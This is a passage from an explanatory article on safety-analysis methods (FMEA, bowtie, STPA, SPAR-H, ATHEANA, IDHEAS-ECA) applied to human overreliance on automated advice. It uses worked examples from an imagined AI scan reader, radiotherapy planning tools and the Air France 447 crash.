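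Teams also choose their own cut-offs. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, a 2025 FMEA, treats scores below 125 as low risk and scores above 250 as high, based on the institution's experience. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, published in 2026, uses a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the number of failures for detailed review manageable. The overreliance row in the imaging example scored 120, which the first team would have classed as low risk and the second would have examined further.

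Defenders of FMEA reply that it is a tool for ranking, not prediction. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis to treatment planning*, a study of proton therapy, describes the goal as ranking failure modes by importance. AAPM tells beginners that there is no perfect score, and that two groups can properly produce different FMEAs because departments work differently. It also notes that teams often sort their tables by severity as well as by risk priority number, which keeps rare catastrophes from being ranked too low. Kisling and colleagues accept that the method is subjective, but value it for finding problems before they hurt anyone.

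This is a fair answer to anyone who reads 480 as a probability, but it helps less when an optimistic detection score changes the order, as it did in the imaging example. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports a small test of whether real detection scores are too optimistic. The researchers planted errors from the FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant in cases, then asked clinical staff to review the cases without telling them that errors might be present.

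| Planted error | Detection score in the FMEA | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment | 2 | 2 of 4 trainee oncologists missed it |
| Contour with missing slices | 5 | No physicist caught it in the final round |
| CT scan that cuts off part of the body | 8 | At least 4 of 5 radiation therapists caught it |

The order is nearly the reverse of what the scores suggest. However, only a handful of people took part, and each group had a different task. The detection score also covers the whole course of treatment, so a later check might have caught what these reviewers missed. The physicists said that contouring was not normally their responsibility and that they saw the approval mainly as a way to move the case along. An analyst who didn't know this might have counted their approval as a safeguard.

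The study also supports the defenders, since the researchers got their list of errors to test from the FMEA. After trainees complained that the treatment form was too condensed, the developers reorganised it, and five new trainees caught every planted error. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, also used the FMEA to write a checklist for reviewing automatically generated plans. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, report a 20% increase in error detection from a checklist. Gains like these are possible even if the risk priority numbers are inaccurate, as long as someone tests the reviewers afterwards.

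The detection score also ignores false alarms. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 automatically generated plans for prostate cancer. The researchers had entered the wrong safety margin around the treatment area in four of them. Two physicists did not comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans whose margins were right. A reviewer who rejected every plan would get the best possible detection score, even though patients would wait longer and the clinic would get little benefit from the tool. FMEA can include underreliance only if the team adds separate rows for it.

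### One failure at a time

An FMEA usually considers each failure on its own, but overreliance can weaken many safeguards at once. Kisling and colleagues scored their FMEA for a clinic that follows standard practice, including a physicist's review of each plan. If staff come to trust the tool and review plans less carefully, wrong beam positions, wrong doses and wrong patient details may all become harder to catch. The FMEA has a row for an inadequate review by the physician, but changing that row does not alter the detection scores in the others, so the team has to notice the connection and rescore them.

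Bowtie analysis makes some of these connections easier to see. The analyst draws one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, forming the shape of a bow tie. Preventive barriers go between the causes and the event, and recovery barriers go between the event and the consequences.

For the scan reader, the central event could be a radiologist accepting a wrong "clear". Causes might include a long queue and months of correct readings from the AI. As preventive barriers, the hospital could limit the number of scans per shift and train radiologists on cases the AI got wrong. On the right, the consequences might be a delayed cancer diagnosis and a lawsuit. As a recovery barrier, a second radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer could still catch the tumour.

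*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) applies failure mode and effects analysis to AI systems that help clinicians make decisions. The researchers examined the causes and consequences of automation bias, and proposed design measures to prevent it and further measures to limit the harm once a system is in use. They left testing how well these measures work to future research.

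That leaves a large gap, because a barrier that looks solid in a diagram may do little in practice. For example, Baroudi and colleagues suggest making users aware of the AI's reasoning as one way to prevent automation bias, and an analyst would naturally draw an explanation of that reasoning as a preventive barrier. But Microsoft's researchers warned that even an incorrect explanation can increase trust, in which case it belongs among the causes. A bowtie can show where the hospital has no barrier, but someone still has to test the existing ones.

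Both methods also have trouble with harm that builds up while every step is working correctly. Suppose the AI reads scans correctly for a year and the radiologist agrees each time. An analyst looking for failures would record nothing, even though the radiologist may have started to check less carefully or lost some of the skill needed to spot an error.

In their written comments, the European centres worried that staff would lose skills as software took over contouring and planning, which would make subtle errors harder to detect. But the highest-scoring failure modes for those two steps were poor contours and a template that did not produce a good plan. An analyst could add a row for "reviewer no longer recognises a bad contour", but a single occurrence score would not show that the risk grows over time or that the software's reliability helps to cause it.

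Regular rescoring could help. Kisling and colleagues describe their FMEA as a "living document" and planned to update it as they gathered data on the tool's performance and on how well their checks detected failures. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, linked a hospital's incident reports to its FMEA to see whether the reports could supply accurate error rates. But incident reports will tend to make the detection score for overreliance look too good, because staff can report only errors that somebody noticed.

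## How does control-based hazard analysis (STPA) explain overreliance?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, starts from the premise that accidents can happen when no part has broken. Teams doing an FMEA start from a list of failures, so they can easily overlook a radiologist who gradually checks less because the AI is usually right. STPA analysts treat safety as a problem of control and work out who directs what, which actions could be unsafe, and why a person or software might take them.

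### Accidents with no broken part

Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for people starting out with STPA uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

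In STPA, the lander's software is a controller, a person or program that acts on a process and receives feedback about it. A controller chooses its actions using a process model, its representation of the process's current state and how the process behaves. In people, this is usually called a mental model. The lander's process model was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened. Overreliance often has a similar explanation. The person acts on a mental model that is wrong about what the automation is doing or can do.

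### The four steps, applied to the scan reader

The analyst begins by identifying the losses that the people involved want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss is a patient dying of a cancer that doctors could have treated. The matching hazard is that a patient with a tumour has a signed report that the scan is clear. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a person in the hazard, because "radiologist is distracted" is only one possible cause and would narrow the search for causes too early.

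The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. In words, the hospital's might look like this:

| Controller | What they control | Feedback they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Staffing, targets, rules for using the AI | Reporting times, complaints, how often radiologists agree with the AI |
| Radiologist | The signed report, requests for more scans | The scan, the AI's reading, occasional biopsy results |
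| Treating doctor | The patient's treatment | The signed report, the patient's symptoms |

The AI gives the radiologist information but has no authority to sign a report. Its maker can change how it behaves by sending an update.

Drawing the diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to make a safe decision. Here, the radiologist rarely finds out about a tumour that they and the AI both missed, because the patient may fall ill a year later and go to another hospital. The managers see how fast the radiologists work and how often they agree with the AI, but neither figure measures whether the reports are right.

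In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The radiologist does not request a follow-up when the scan shows a suspicious lesion |
| Taking the action | The radiologist signs off a scan as clear when a tumour is present |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The radiologist reports a bleed after the time for treating it has passed |
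| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The radiologist stops examining a scan before reaching the second lung |

Each entry must include the actual conditions that make the action unsafe, such as "when a tumour is present". The analyst considers the radiologist's beliefs later, as a possible cause.

Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard won't work. This matters for overreliance because the safeguard is often a human check, and in the imaging FMEA that check received a good score before anyone had tested it. In an STPA, the first radiologist's unsafe action would stay on the list even if a second radiologist were added, and the second would be another controller with unsafe actions of their own.

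The last step is to write causal scenarios that explain why someone might take the unsafe action. Leveson (2024), in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, gives an example of a pressurised system with two relief valves. An operator tells the software to open the first valve. The software sends the command and reports that the valve has opened, without confirming it. The valve is stuck, but the operator believes the report and doesn't open the backup, so the system explodes. Thomas (2020) describes a pilot who raises the nose at low airspeed, believing that the automatic throttle will "wake up" and add power. The pilot has too little feedback to tell that it won't.

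For the radiologist who signs off a scan as clear when a tumour is present, the scenarios could include these:

- **A blank screen.** The AI failed to process the scan, so no marks appear. The radiologist takes this to mean that the AI found nothing.
- **A narrow tool.** The AI looks only for lung tumours, but the radiologist believes that "clear" also covers the spine, where the tumour is.
- **A good record.** The radiologist has agreed with the AI for a year and has never heard of a missed cancer, so they believe its "clear" readings are safe and give each scan a few seconds.
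- **A long queue.** The radiologist suspects that the AI is wrong, but 80 scans are waiting, managers track reporting times, and overruling the AI means filling in a form. The radiologist signs.

Each scenario suggests a different remedy. The software could display "not analysed" when it fails, and list the parts of the body it examined. The hospital could send biopsy results back to the radiologist who signed the report. In the last scenario, the radiologist already doubts the AI, so training them to be more sceptical would achieve little. Managers would do better to change the target or drop the form.

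An FMEA team could also list these as four causes of one failure, but the control structure shows the missing feedback, which makes it easier to find the case where a good record misleads the radiologist.

### Why the action seemed right

Leveson and Thomas do name complacency and overreliance in their handbook, but only as one item in a list of reasons why a person's mental model may be wrong. France, in *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT thesis, found that STPA made analysts consider how conditions lead to human error but gave them little guidance on why people behave as they do. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, a conference paper, presented an extension to fill this gap. For each unsafe action, the analyst asks:

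1. How did the person choose the action?
2. What did they believe about the process, the automation and the surroundings?
3. How did they come to believe it?

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) shows how this works on a car that parks itself. In the unsafe action it analyses, the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver might believe that the system will brake automatically, or that it is still on when it has switched itself off. The analyst then asks where that belief came from. Perhaps the driver didn't notice the system switching off, or noticed a change but misunderstood it. A better warning light might help with the first problem, but the second needs a clearer message.

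A driver can also fail to brake despite knowing that the system is on, that an obstacle is in the way and that the car hasn't reacted. They may be waiting for the system to act, trying to switch it off first, or unaware that the brake pedal works during automatic parking. An analyst who looked only for false beliefs about the obstacle would miss these causes.

Green and colleagues compared four designs. For a system that only steered, they found 42 possible unsafe actions by the driver and 5 by the computer. For one that also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles, they found 44 by the driver and 28 by the computer. The driver could make about as many kinds of error even though the computer had taken over most of the work. Counts of possible errors don't show which design would have more crashes.

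### Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension with scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. Leveson and Thomas explain that the electronic flight controls kept working, but in a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Recovery requires lowering the nose, but the pilot flying raised it.

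France and Thomas focused on how pilots control the nose during stall recovery, so the unsafe action is raising the nose when the aircraft is stalling. Possible answers to the three questions come from other accounts of the accident.

The crew may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. According to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, Airbus pilots learned that this was true in the normal mode, in which they spent all their flying time. It stopped being true when the mode changed. Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447* suggests that the crew also mistook the shaking caused by the stall for turbulence, because they were expecting bad weather.

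The feedback they received could have supported these beliefs. The speed display rose towards the upper limit while the real speed was dropping, according to NASA's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012). The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the designers had made it switch off when the aircraft flew too slowly for its measurements of the wings' angle to the air to count as valid. As a result, the warning stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick and returned when he pushed forward, which HPT Institute (2014) says may have confused the crew. A pilot could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

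Pilots' training also helps explain the choice of action. They had mostly practised stalls at low altitude, where the priority was to lose as little height as possible. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that some pilots respond to a stall by applying full power, pulling back and relying on the aircraft's protection to do the rest. With the protection switched off, this makes the stall worse. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster*, add that cockpit automation limits the experience pilots can gain, so a crew may have to take over in conditions they have rarely handled themselves.

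On this account, the crew relied on a protection that had worked on all their earlier flights, and the cockpit gave them poor evidence that it was no longer active. Telling crews to trust the automation less would not fix the misleading warning. The account is partly guesswork, because the crew did not comment on the stall warnings and investigators have to infer what they believed. The example shows that the three questions can organise the explanation of a known accident, which is easier than predicting a new one.

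### Teams and divided authority

The scenarios so far involve one person and one automated system. In a team, people and machines may share tasks, hand them over or help each other, and each may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 MIT thesis, extended STPA to cover this. The method, STPA-Teaming, adds nine features of collaboration to the control structure, and the analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of actions by different controllers. Four kinds of problem with authority guide the search. In the hospital, they might look like this:

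| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The AI checks the lungs and the radiologist assumes it has also checked the bones, so nobody checks them |
| Overlap | The AI and a nurse both reorder the queue, and an urgent scan ends up at the back |
| Transfer | The AI passes a difficult scan back to the radiologist just as the shift changes, and neither radiologist picks it up |
| Mismatch | The radiologist is responsible for the report but needs a manager's approval to overrule the AI |

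The gap resembles a failure that language models suggested for the FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant, in which staff silently leave responsibility to others. In STPA-Teaming, however, the analyst searches for such gaps systematically. The number of combinations grows quickly with team size, so Kopeikin used an algorithm that keeps it manageable by working at a more abstract level.

Kopeikin tried the method on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly as a team. It identified causes of unsafe combinations that were linked to how the team collaborated and that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is a reasonable sign that analysing each controller separately can miss problems with reliance between them. But the method's inventor made the comparison, and the additional causes are only useful if they could plausibly lead to an accident.

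Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, on a Norwegian military course. Trainees controlled up to three drones and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. When they swapped roles, they sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" led them to miss other cues. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue a task. An operator with these doubts might check a reliable drone too often or fail to check an unreliable one.

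Stensrud and colleagues recommended clearer displays of task status and authority, and more scenario-based training. They had already observed coordination problems on the course when they chose the method, so the study shows that STPA-Coordination can help turn observations into design requirements, but not that analysts would have foreseen the problems from the drones' design.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026) that STPA alone is weak at explaining the mental and organisational causes of unsafe actions. They combine it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, supervision and the organisation. An analyst might trace a shore operator's missed alarm to fatigue, then to a supervisor who allowed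 long shifts, and finally to a company that hired too few operators.

France's thesis supports the criticism about mental causes. The criticism about organisations is weaker, because analysts can include managers and regulators as controllers in an ordinary STPA, as in the hospital's control structure. Leveson and Thomas also place HFACS among the methods that treat accidents as chains of failures, the view that STPA was meant to replace. A list of HFACS categories may still help a team that has no human factors expert and would otherwise end its analysis at "operator missed the alarm".

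### Looking for reliance problems before anything is built

Analysts can start an STPA when a system is only a concept, while changes are still cheap. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose another method for the early stages of design. It is closer to FMEA because it uses a list of failure modes, but the analyst applies them to the points where a person and an AI exchange information. The analyst:

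1. draws the activities of the person and the AI side by side, as two cycles of observing, making sense of what they observe, deciding and acting;
2. marks each point where one passes something to the other;
3. applies general failure modes to each point;
4. adapts these to the system in question;
5. traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Two sets of questions help with the third step. The first covers the machine's behaviour, such as how accurate its output is and whether a small change in the input can greatly change the output. The second covers whether the person is using the output as the designer intended.

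The worked example is an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. Larwood and colleagues based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the AI recommends a sequence that the controller can't understand. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI, which is underreliance. The controller may instead follow the recommendation without understanding it, which is overreliance. The analyst traces backwards and finds that the AI may be working with data at the edge of what its designers planned for, or changing its recommendation when the data changes slightly.

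Designers could use this result before writing any code, for example by requiring the AI to keep its recommendation stable unless something important changes. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance. But the same flaw could lead controllers to rely on the AI too much or too little, and the analysis can't establish which. A designer who guessed wrong might add a warning against trusting the AI when controllers already ignore it, which would make them rely on it even less.

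### How much weight the scenarios can bear

The quality of an STPA depends heavily on who does it. Leveson and Thomas recommend bringing in human factors experts and warn that their own guidance on causes is almost surely incomplete. They describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but a team can still miss reasons for an action. For example, a team that has never watched radiologists work might overlook the form they have to fill in to overrule the AI.

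The method also produces many results. Green and colleagues found between 47 and 72 unsafe actions for each parking system, and one action can have many causes. If the hospital found 50 unsafe actions with four scenarios each, it would have 200 scenarios to review. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This would separate a missed cancer from a minor delay, but it wouldn't help the hospital choose between the radiologist's four scenarios, because they all end in the same missed tumour.

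There is little evidence on whether STPA's scenarios match later accidents. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) acknowledges that few scientific comparisons exist and describes the best one, from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, experts analysed it with HAZOP, a method in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. They generated 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team later carried out an STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time, and anticipated the causes of the fire.

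This is a fair test of STPA, but it covers only one plant and one incident. The missing cut-off was also a flaw in the plant's design, so the result only indirectly supports scenarios about what people believe. Leveson says other published comparisons often used inexperienced STPA teams, who did the analysis badly. That may be true, but most hospitals would have inexperienced teams too.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), describes a second case, in which a new naval vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service. The project had ignored an STPA of the vessel's positioning system, and Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" one of its scenarios. This case is weaker because, if an analysis lists enough scenarios, one of them will probably resemble whatever happens. A better test would also count the scenarios that never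 came true and the accidents that nobody predicted.

The most common complaint about STPA is that it gives no probabilities, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how many tumours its radiologists will miss. Leveson, who asked in 2024 whether a bad number is worse than none, replies that nobody can predict these likelihoods accurately. Past failure rates are a poor guide to a new design, and software that does exactly what its designers specified has no failure rate. People are also bad at estimating risk, and tend to treat an event as unlikely if they can't easily imagine how it would happen.

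Leveson supports this with the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter. The assessment rated a loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, although such a loss had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. An STPA found realistic ways for this and other supposedly improbable failures to happen. Leveson also criticises risk assessments that assume crews will notice a failure and respond correctly, an assumption that also weakened Boeing's assessment of the 737 Max.

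Leveson instead proposes judging hazards by the strength of the available controls, which avoids inventing a probability. For example, the hospital might rate hiding the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded their own as a stronger control than a warning in the manual. But someone still has to judge how strong each control is, and that judgement can be as optimistic as a low detection score in an FMEA.

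Leveson's objection is also less convincing for overreliance than for hidden design flaws. A hospital can't meaningfully estimate the probability of a flaw nobody has thought of, but it can plant wrong readings among real ones and count how many its radiologists accept. It needs that count to tell whether the better model in the earlier example would let through 5 errors or 12. STPA can help the hospital decide which wrong readings to plant and under what conditions, such as a "clear" on a spinal tumour near the end of a long shift.

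## Can human reliability analysis estimate how often people miss AI errors?

Nuclear regulators need to know how likely a control-room crew is to mishandle an accident that has never happened, so they can't rely on counting past mistakes. Engineers developed human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate this likelihood from a description of the task and the conditions. A hospital could use HRA before any radiologist has worked with the AI scan reader. In principle, HRA can estimate how often radiologists will accept the AI's wrong readings, which STPA doesn't do.

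### From a task to a probability

An HRA usually produces a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task. The analyst:

1. defines the task and what counts as failing at it;
2. finds a base probability for that type of task;
3. judges the performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or interface quality that make an error more or less likely;
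4. adjusts the base probability to account for them;
5. puts the result into a model of the whole accident, alongside the chances that pumps, valves or software fail.

The definition in step 1 matters especially for AI. The 10 errors that got through with the hospital's first model were 25% of the AI's wrong readings, but only 1% of all scans. An analyst who multiplied the 1% by the AI's 4% error rate would count the rarity of AI errors twice and predict 0.4 missed errors instead of 10.

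### Four methods in forty years

Developers around the world have produced about fifty methods for human reliability analysis (HRA), according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra. Four of these methods show how the field has changed.

The Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP) is arguably the oldest method of human reliability analysis. Alan Swain worked on it from the 1960s, and the full handbook, for nuclear control rooms, came out in 1983. The analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up an error probability for each. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, note that analysts still use these probabilities, including in other industries and with much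 newer equipment.

In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which looks for situations that would lead a competent crew to do the wrong thing. SPAR-H, which fits on a worksheet, followed in 2005. Boring and Blackman describe it as reliable, easy to use and widespread among industry and regulators. The most recent of the four, set out in the NRC's 2022 manual *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, models an error as a failure of a mental function such as noticing or understanding.

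None of these methods has a ready-made category for software that offers its own diagnosis. *Report 5*, part of an online reference on AI in nuclear plants, applies SPAR-H, ATHEANA and IDHEAS-ECA to operators with an AI adviser and concludes that all three need extending.

### A SPAR-H calculation for the scan reader

SPAR-H divides human activity into diagnosis, which means working out what is going on, and action. A diagnosis starts with an error probability of 0.01 and an action with 0.001. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics (which includes the interface), procedures, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier:

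human error probability = base probability × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8

Suppose the AI has wrongly marked a scan as clear. The radiologist has to work out whether the patient has a tumour, which is a diagnosis. If every factor is normal, the radiologist accepts 1% of the wrong readings, or fewer than one of the 40.

The analyst now has to decide which factor should account for the AI's wrong advice. SPAR-H's ergonomics factor is a natural choice because it covers the adequacy of computer software. Rating the interface "poor" multiplies the error probability of 0.01 by 10, which gives 0.10. Rating it "missing or misleading" multiplies it by 50, which gives 0.50. The SPAR-H manual uses "misleading" for inaccurate instruments, and an AI that wrongly reports a scan as "clear" fits that description. But the radiologist also has the scan, which is accurate, so another analyst could reasonably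 choose "poor".

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts could instead treat the AI as part of the task's complexity, or ask whether the person has enough training to deal with it. The table shows how each choice would affect the estimate if everything else were normal.

| How the analyst rates the situation | Multiplier | Human error probability | Wrong readings accepted out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
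| Good interface | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Moderately complex task | 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Highly complex task | 5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Little experience or training | 10 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Poor interface | 10 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Missing or misleading interface | 50 | 0.50 | 20 |

The radiologist, the software and the scans are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. An analyst might get the estimate in the top row by rating the AI on its usual performance, which is very good. To avoid this, the analyst has to rate the interface as it is when the AI is wrong.

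Adding more factors brings up another problem. Suppose the queue is long, so stress is high (×2), and the lesion is faint, so the task is moderately complex (×2). With a poor interface, the combined multiplier is 40 and the probability is 0.40. With a misleading one, the multiplier is 200 and the probability is 2, which is impossible. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors:

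human error probability = base × multiplier ÷ (base × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

This multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the estimated probability can't exceed 1. The estimates become 0.29 and 0.67, which means the radiologist would accept about 12 or about 27 of the 40 wrong readings. The difference still comes entirely from the rating of the interface.

SPAR-H also has no factor for how rarely the AI makes mistakes. Unless the analyst changed a rating, it would give the same probability for the hospital's first model and its better one, even though acceptance rose from 25% to 60%. If the analyst were impressed by the new model and raised the interface rating from "poor" to "good", the estimate would fall from 0.10 to 0.005 even though the real figure had risen.

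### Four outcomes for every scan

A human error probability becomes useful once the analyst combines it with the chance that the AI is wrong. Safety engineers often do this with an event tree, which branches wherever events can go more than one way. *Report 5* recommends adding one branching point for whether the AI's advice is right and another for whether the person follows or overrides it.

Take the hospital's first model again, with its 4% error rate and 25% acceptance rate, and suppose the radiologist also overrides 2% of the right readings. Multiplying along each branch gives four outcomes:

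| AI's reading | Radiologist | Calculation | Share of scans | Scans per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | 96% × 98% | 94.08% | 940.8 |
| Right | Overrides it | 96% × 2% | 1.92% | 19.2 |
| Wrong | Follows it | 4% × 25% | 1.00% | 10 |
| Wrong | Overrides it | 4% × 75% | 3.00% | 30 |

If each scan has a yes-or-no answer, the second and third rows are the errors. Overreliance causes 10 wrong reports and underreliance causes 19.2. Underreliance causes more because right readings are 24 times as common as wrong ones, even though the radiologist is far more likely to accept a wrong reading than to reject a right one.

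The tree also shows how much the radiologist contributes. The AI alone would produce 40 wrong reports. The radiologist corrects 30 of them but adds 19.2 new ones, so the total falls only to 29.2. If the radiologist overrode more than about 3.1% of the AI's correct readings, together they would make more errors than the AI alone.

This threshold is much lower for the better model. It is wrong on 20 scans in 1,000, and a radiologist who accepts 60% of its wrong readings corrects only 8. Overriding 0.8% of the right readings would cancel the benefit. A radiologist who checks less will probably also override fewer right readings, so the analyst needs to estimate the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong override together.

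Which branch is worse depends on how much harm the errors cause as well as how many there are. Overriding a correct "clear" may lead to an unnecessary second scan, but overriding a correct mark on a tumour can do as much harm as accepting a wrong "clear". A full analysis would split the AI's readings into "tumour" and "clear" and use a separate tree for each.

Most HRAs would leave out the second row because it isn't on their list of failures. *Human Reliability Analysis*, a page from the same reference as *Report 5*, proposes adding "override correct AI" as a separate failure, along with following incorrect AI and failing to notice when the AI has made up information.

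### Wrong actions that seem right

HRA has its own distinction between omission and commission errors. Swain defines an omission error as failing to take a required action, and a commission error as taking an incorrect or unnecessary one (explained in Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*). These definitions are broader than the ones used for AI because they also cover errors made without automated advice.

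Analysts long concentrated on omissions, such as an operator failing to start a pump. Omissions are easy to place in a model of a nuclear accident because the model starts with the safety functions that have to work, such as cooling the reactor, and the emergency procedures list what the crew must do. Wrong actions, such as stopping a pump that is working, have no obvious place in the model because the list of possible ones is almost endless and most look too foolish to include.

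The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 showed that such an action can seem sensible. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but an indicator light suggested it had closed. Another instrument suggested the reactor system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted.

A wrong AI recommendation can lead people to do something they wouldn't normally do. For example, a nurse might give a patient ten times the usual dose of a drug if the software recommended it and gave a plausible reason. An analyst who considers only the actions in the procedure would miss this error.

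ATHEANA deals with the problem by starting from the wrong action. The analyst asks what combination of conditions would make it look right, and describes the ways in which events could depart from what the crew expects. Experts then estimate how often this combination, called an error-forcing context, would arise and how likely people would be to make the error in it:

probability of the error = sum over contexts of (probability of the context × probability of the error in that context)

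An error-forcing context for the scan reader might be a faint lesion near the end of a long shift, in a patient whose earlier scans were all clear. Suppose 20% of the AI's wrong readings fall in this context and the radiologist accepts 85% of them, but accepts only 10% of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25, the same 25% as before. But 8 of the 40 wrong readings account for 6.8 of the 10 errors that get through, which the hospital could not have learned from the average rate alone. If it reduced the acceptance rate in this context to 10%, only 4 errors would get through.

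ATHEANA's weakness is that its probabilities come from experts' judgement, and people are poor at predicting how they will behave with automation. Stein describes cockpit experiments in which pilots shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. A panel of experienced radiologists might be just as mistaken if asked how often they would accept an obviously wrong "clear".

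*HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, from the same online reference, suggests using ATHEANA to find the dangerous situations, then IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the person's thinking fails in them, and then SPAR-H to produce the probability. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but the final probability would still depend on which SPAR-H category the analyst chose for the AI.

### What IDHEAS-ECA adds

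IDHEAS-ECA breaks a task into five functions, and an error occurs when any of them fails. A radiologist could fail in different ways with the same wrong "clear":

| Function | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Detection | Does not look at the part of the lung that contains the lesion |
| Understanding | Sees the lesion but takes it for an old scar because the AI did not mark it |
| Decisionmaking | Suspects a tumour but goes along with the AI |
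| Action execution | Decides to report the tumour but signs the AI's draft by mistake |
| Interteam coordination | Expects the chest clinic to check the scan again, while the clinic relies on the report |

This separates problems that SPAR-H would combine in a single diagnosis. A brighter screen might help a radiologist detect a lesion, but it would not help one who sees the lesion and defers to the AI.

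*HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* calls IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend, because its "teamwork" function could cover a person and an AI as well as two people. However, IDHEAS-ECA has no function with that name. Its fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, and teamwork within a team is one of the 20 factors that influence the other functions. An analyst could still treat the AI as a team member and rate its teamwork with the radiologist, but the weights for that factor come from work on human teams, whose members can ask one another what they mean and notice when a colleague looks unsure.

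The calculation differs from SPAR-H's too. Three factors set the base probability: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how available and reliable the information is. The remaining 17 modify it. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the formula for one type of failure, which in simplified notation is:

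human error probability = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ r

Here, each b is a base probability, each w is the weight of a modifying factor, and r allows for a chance to recover from the error.

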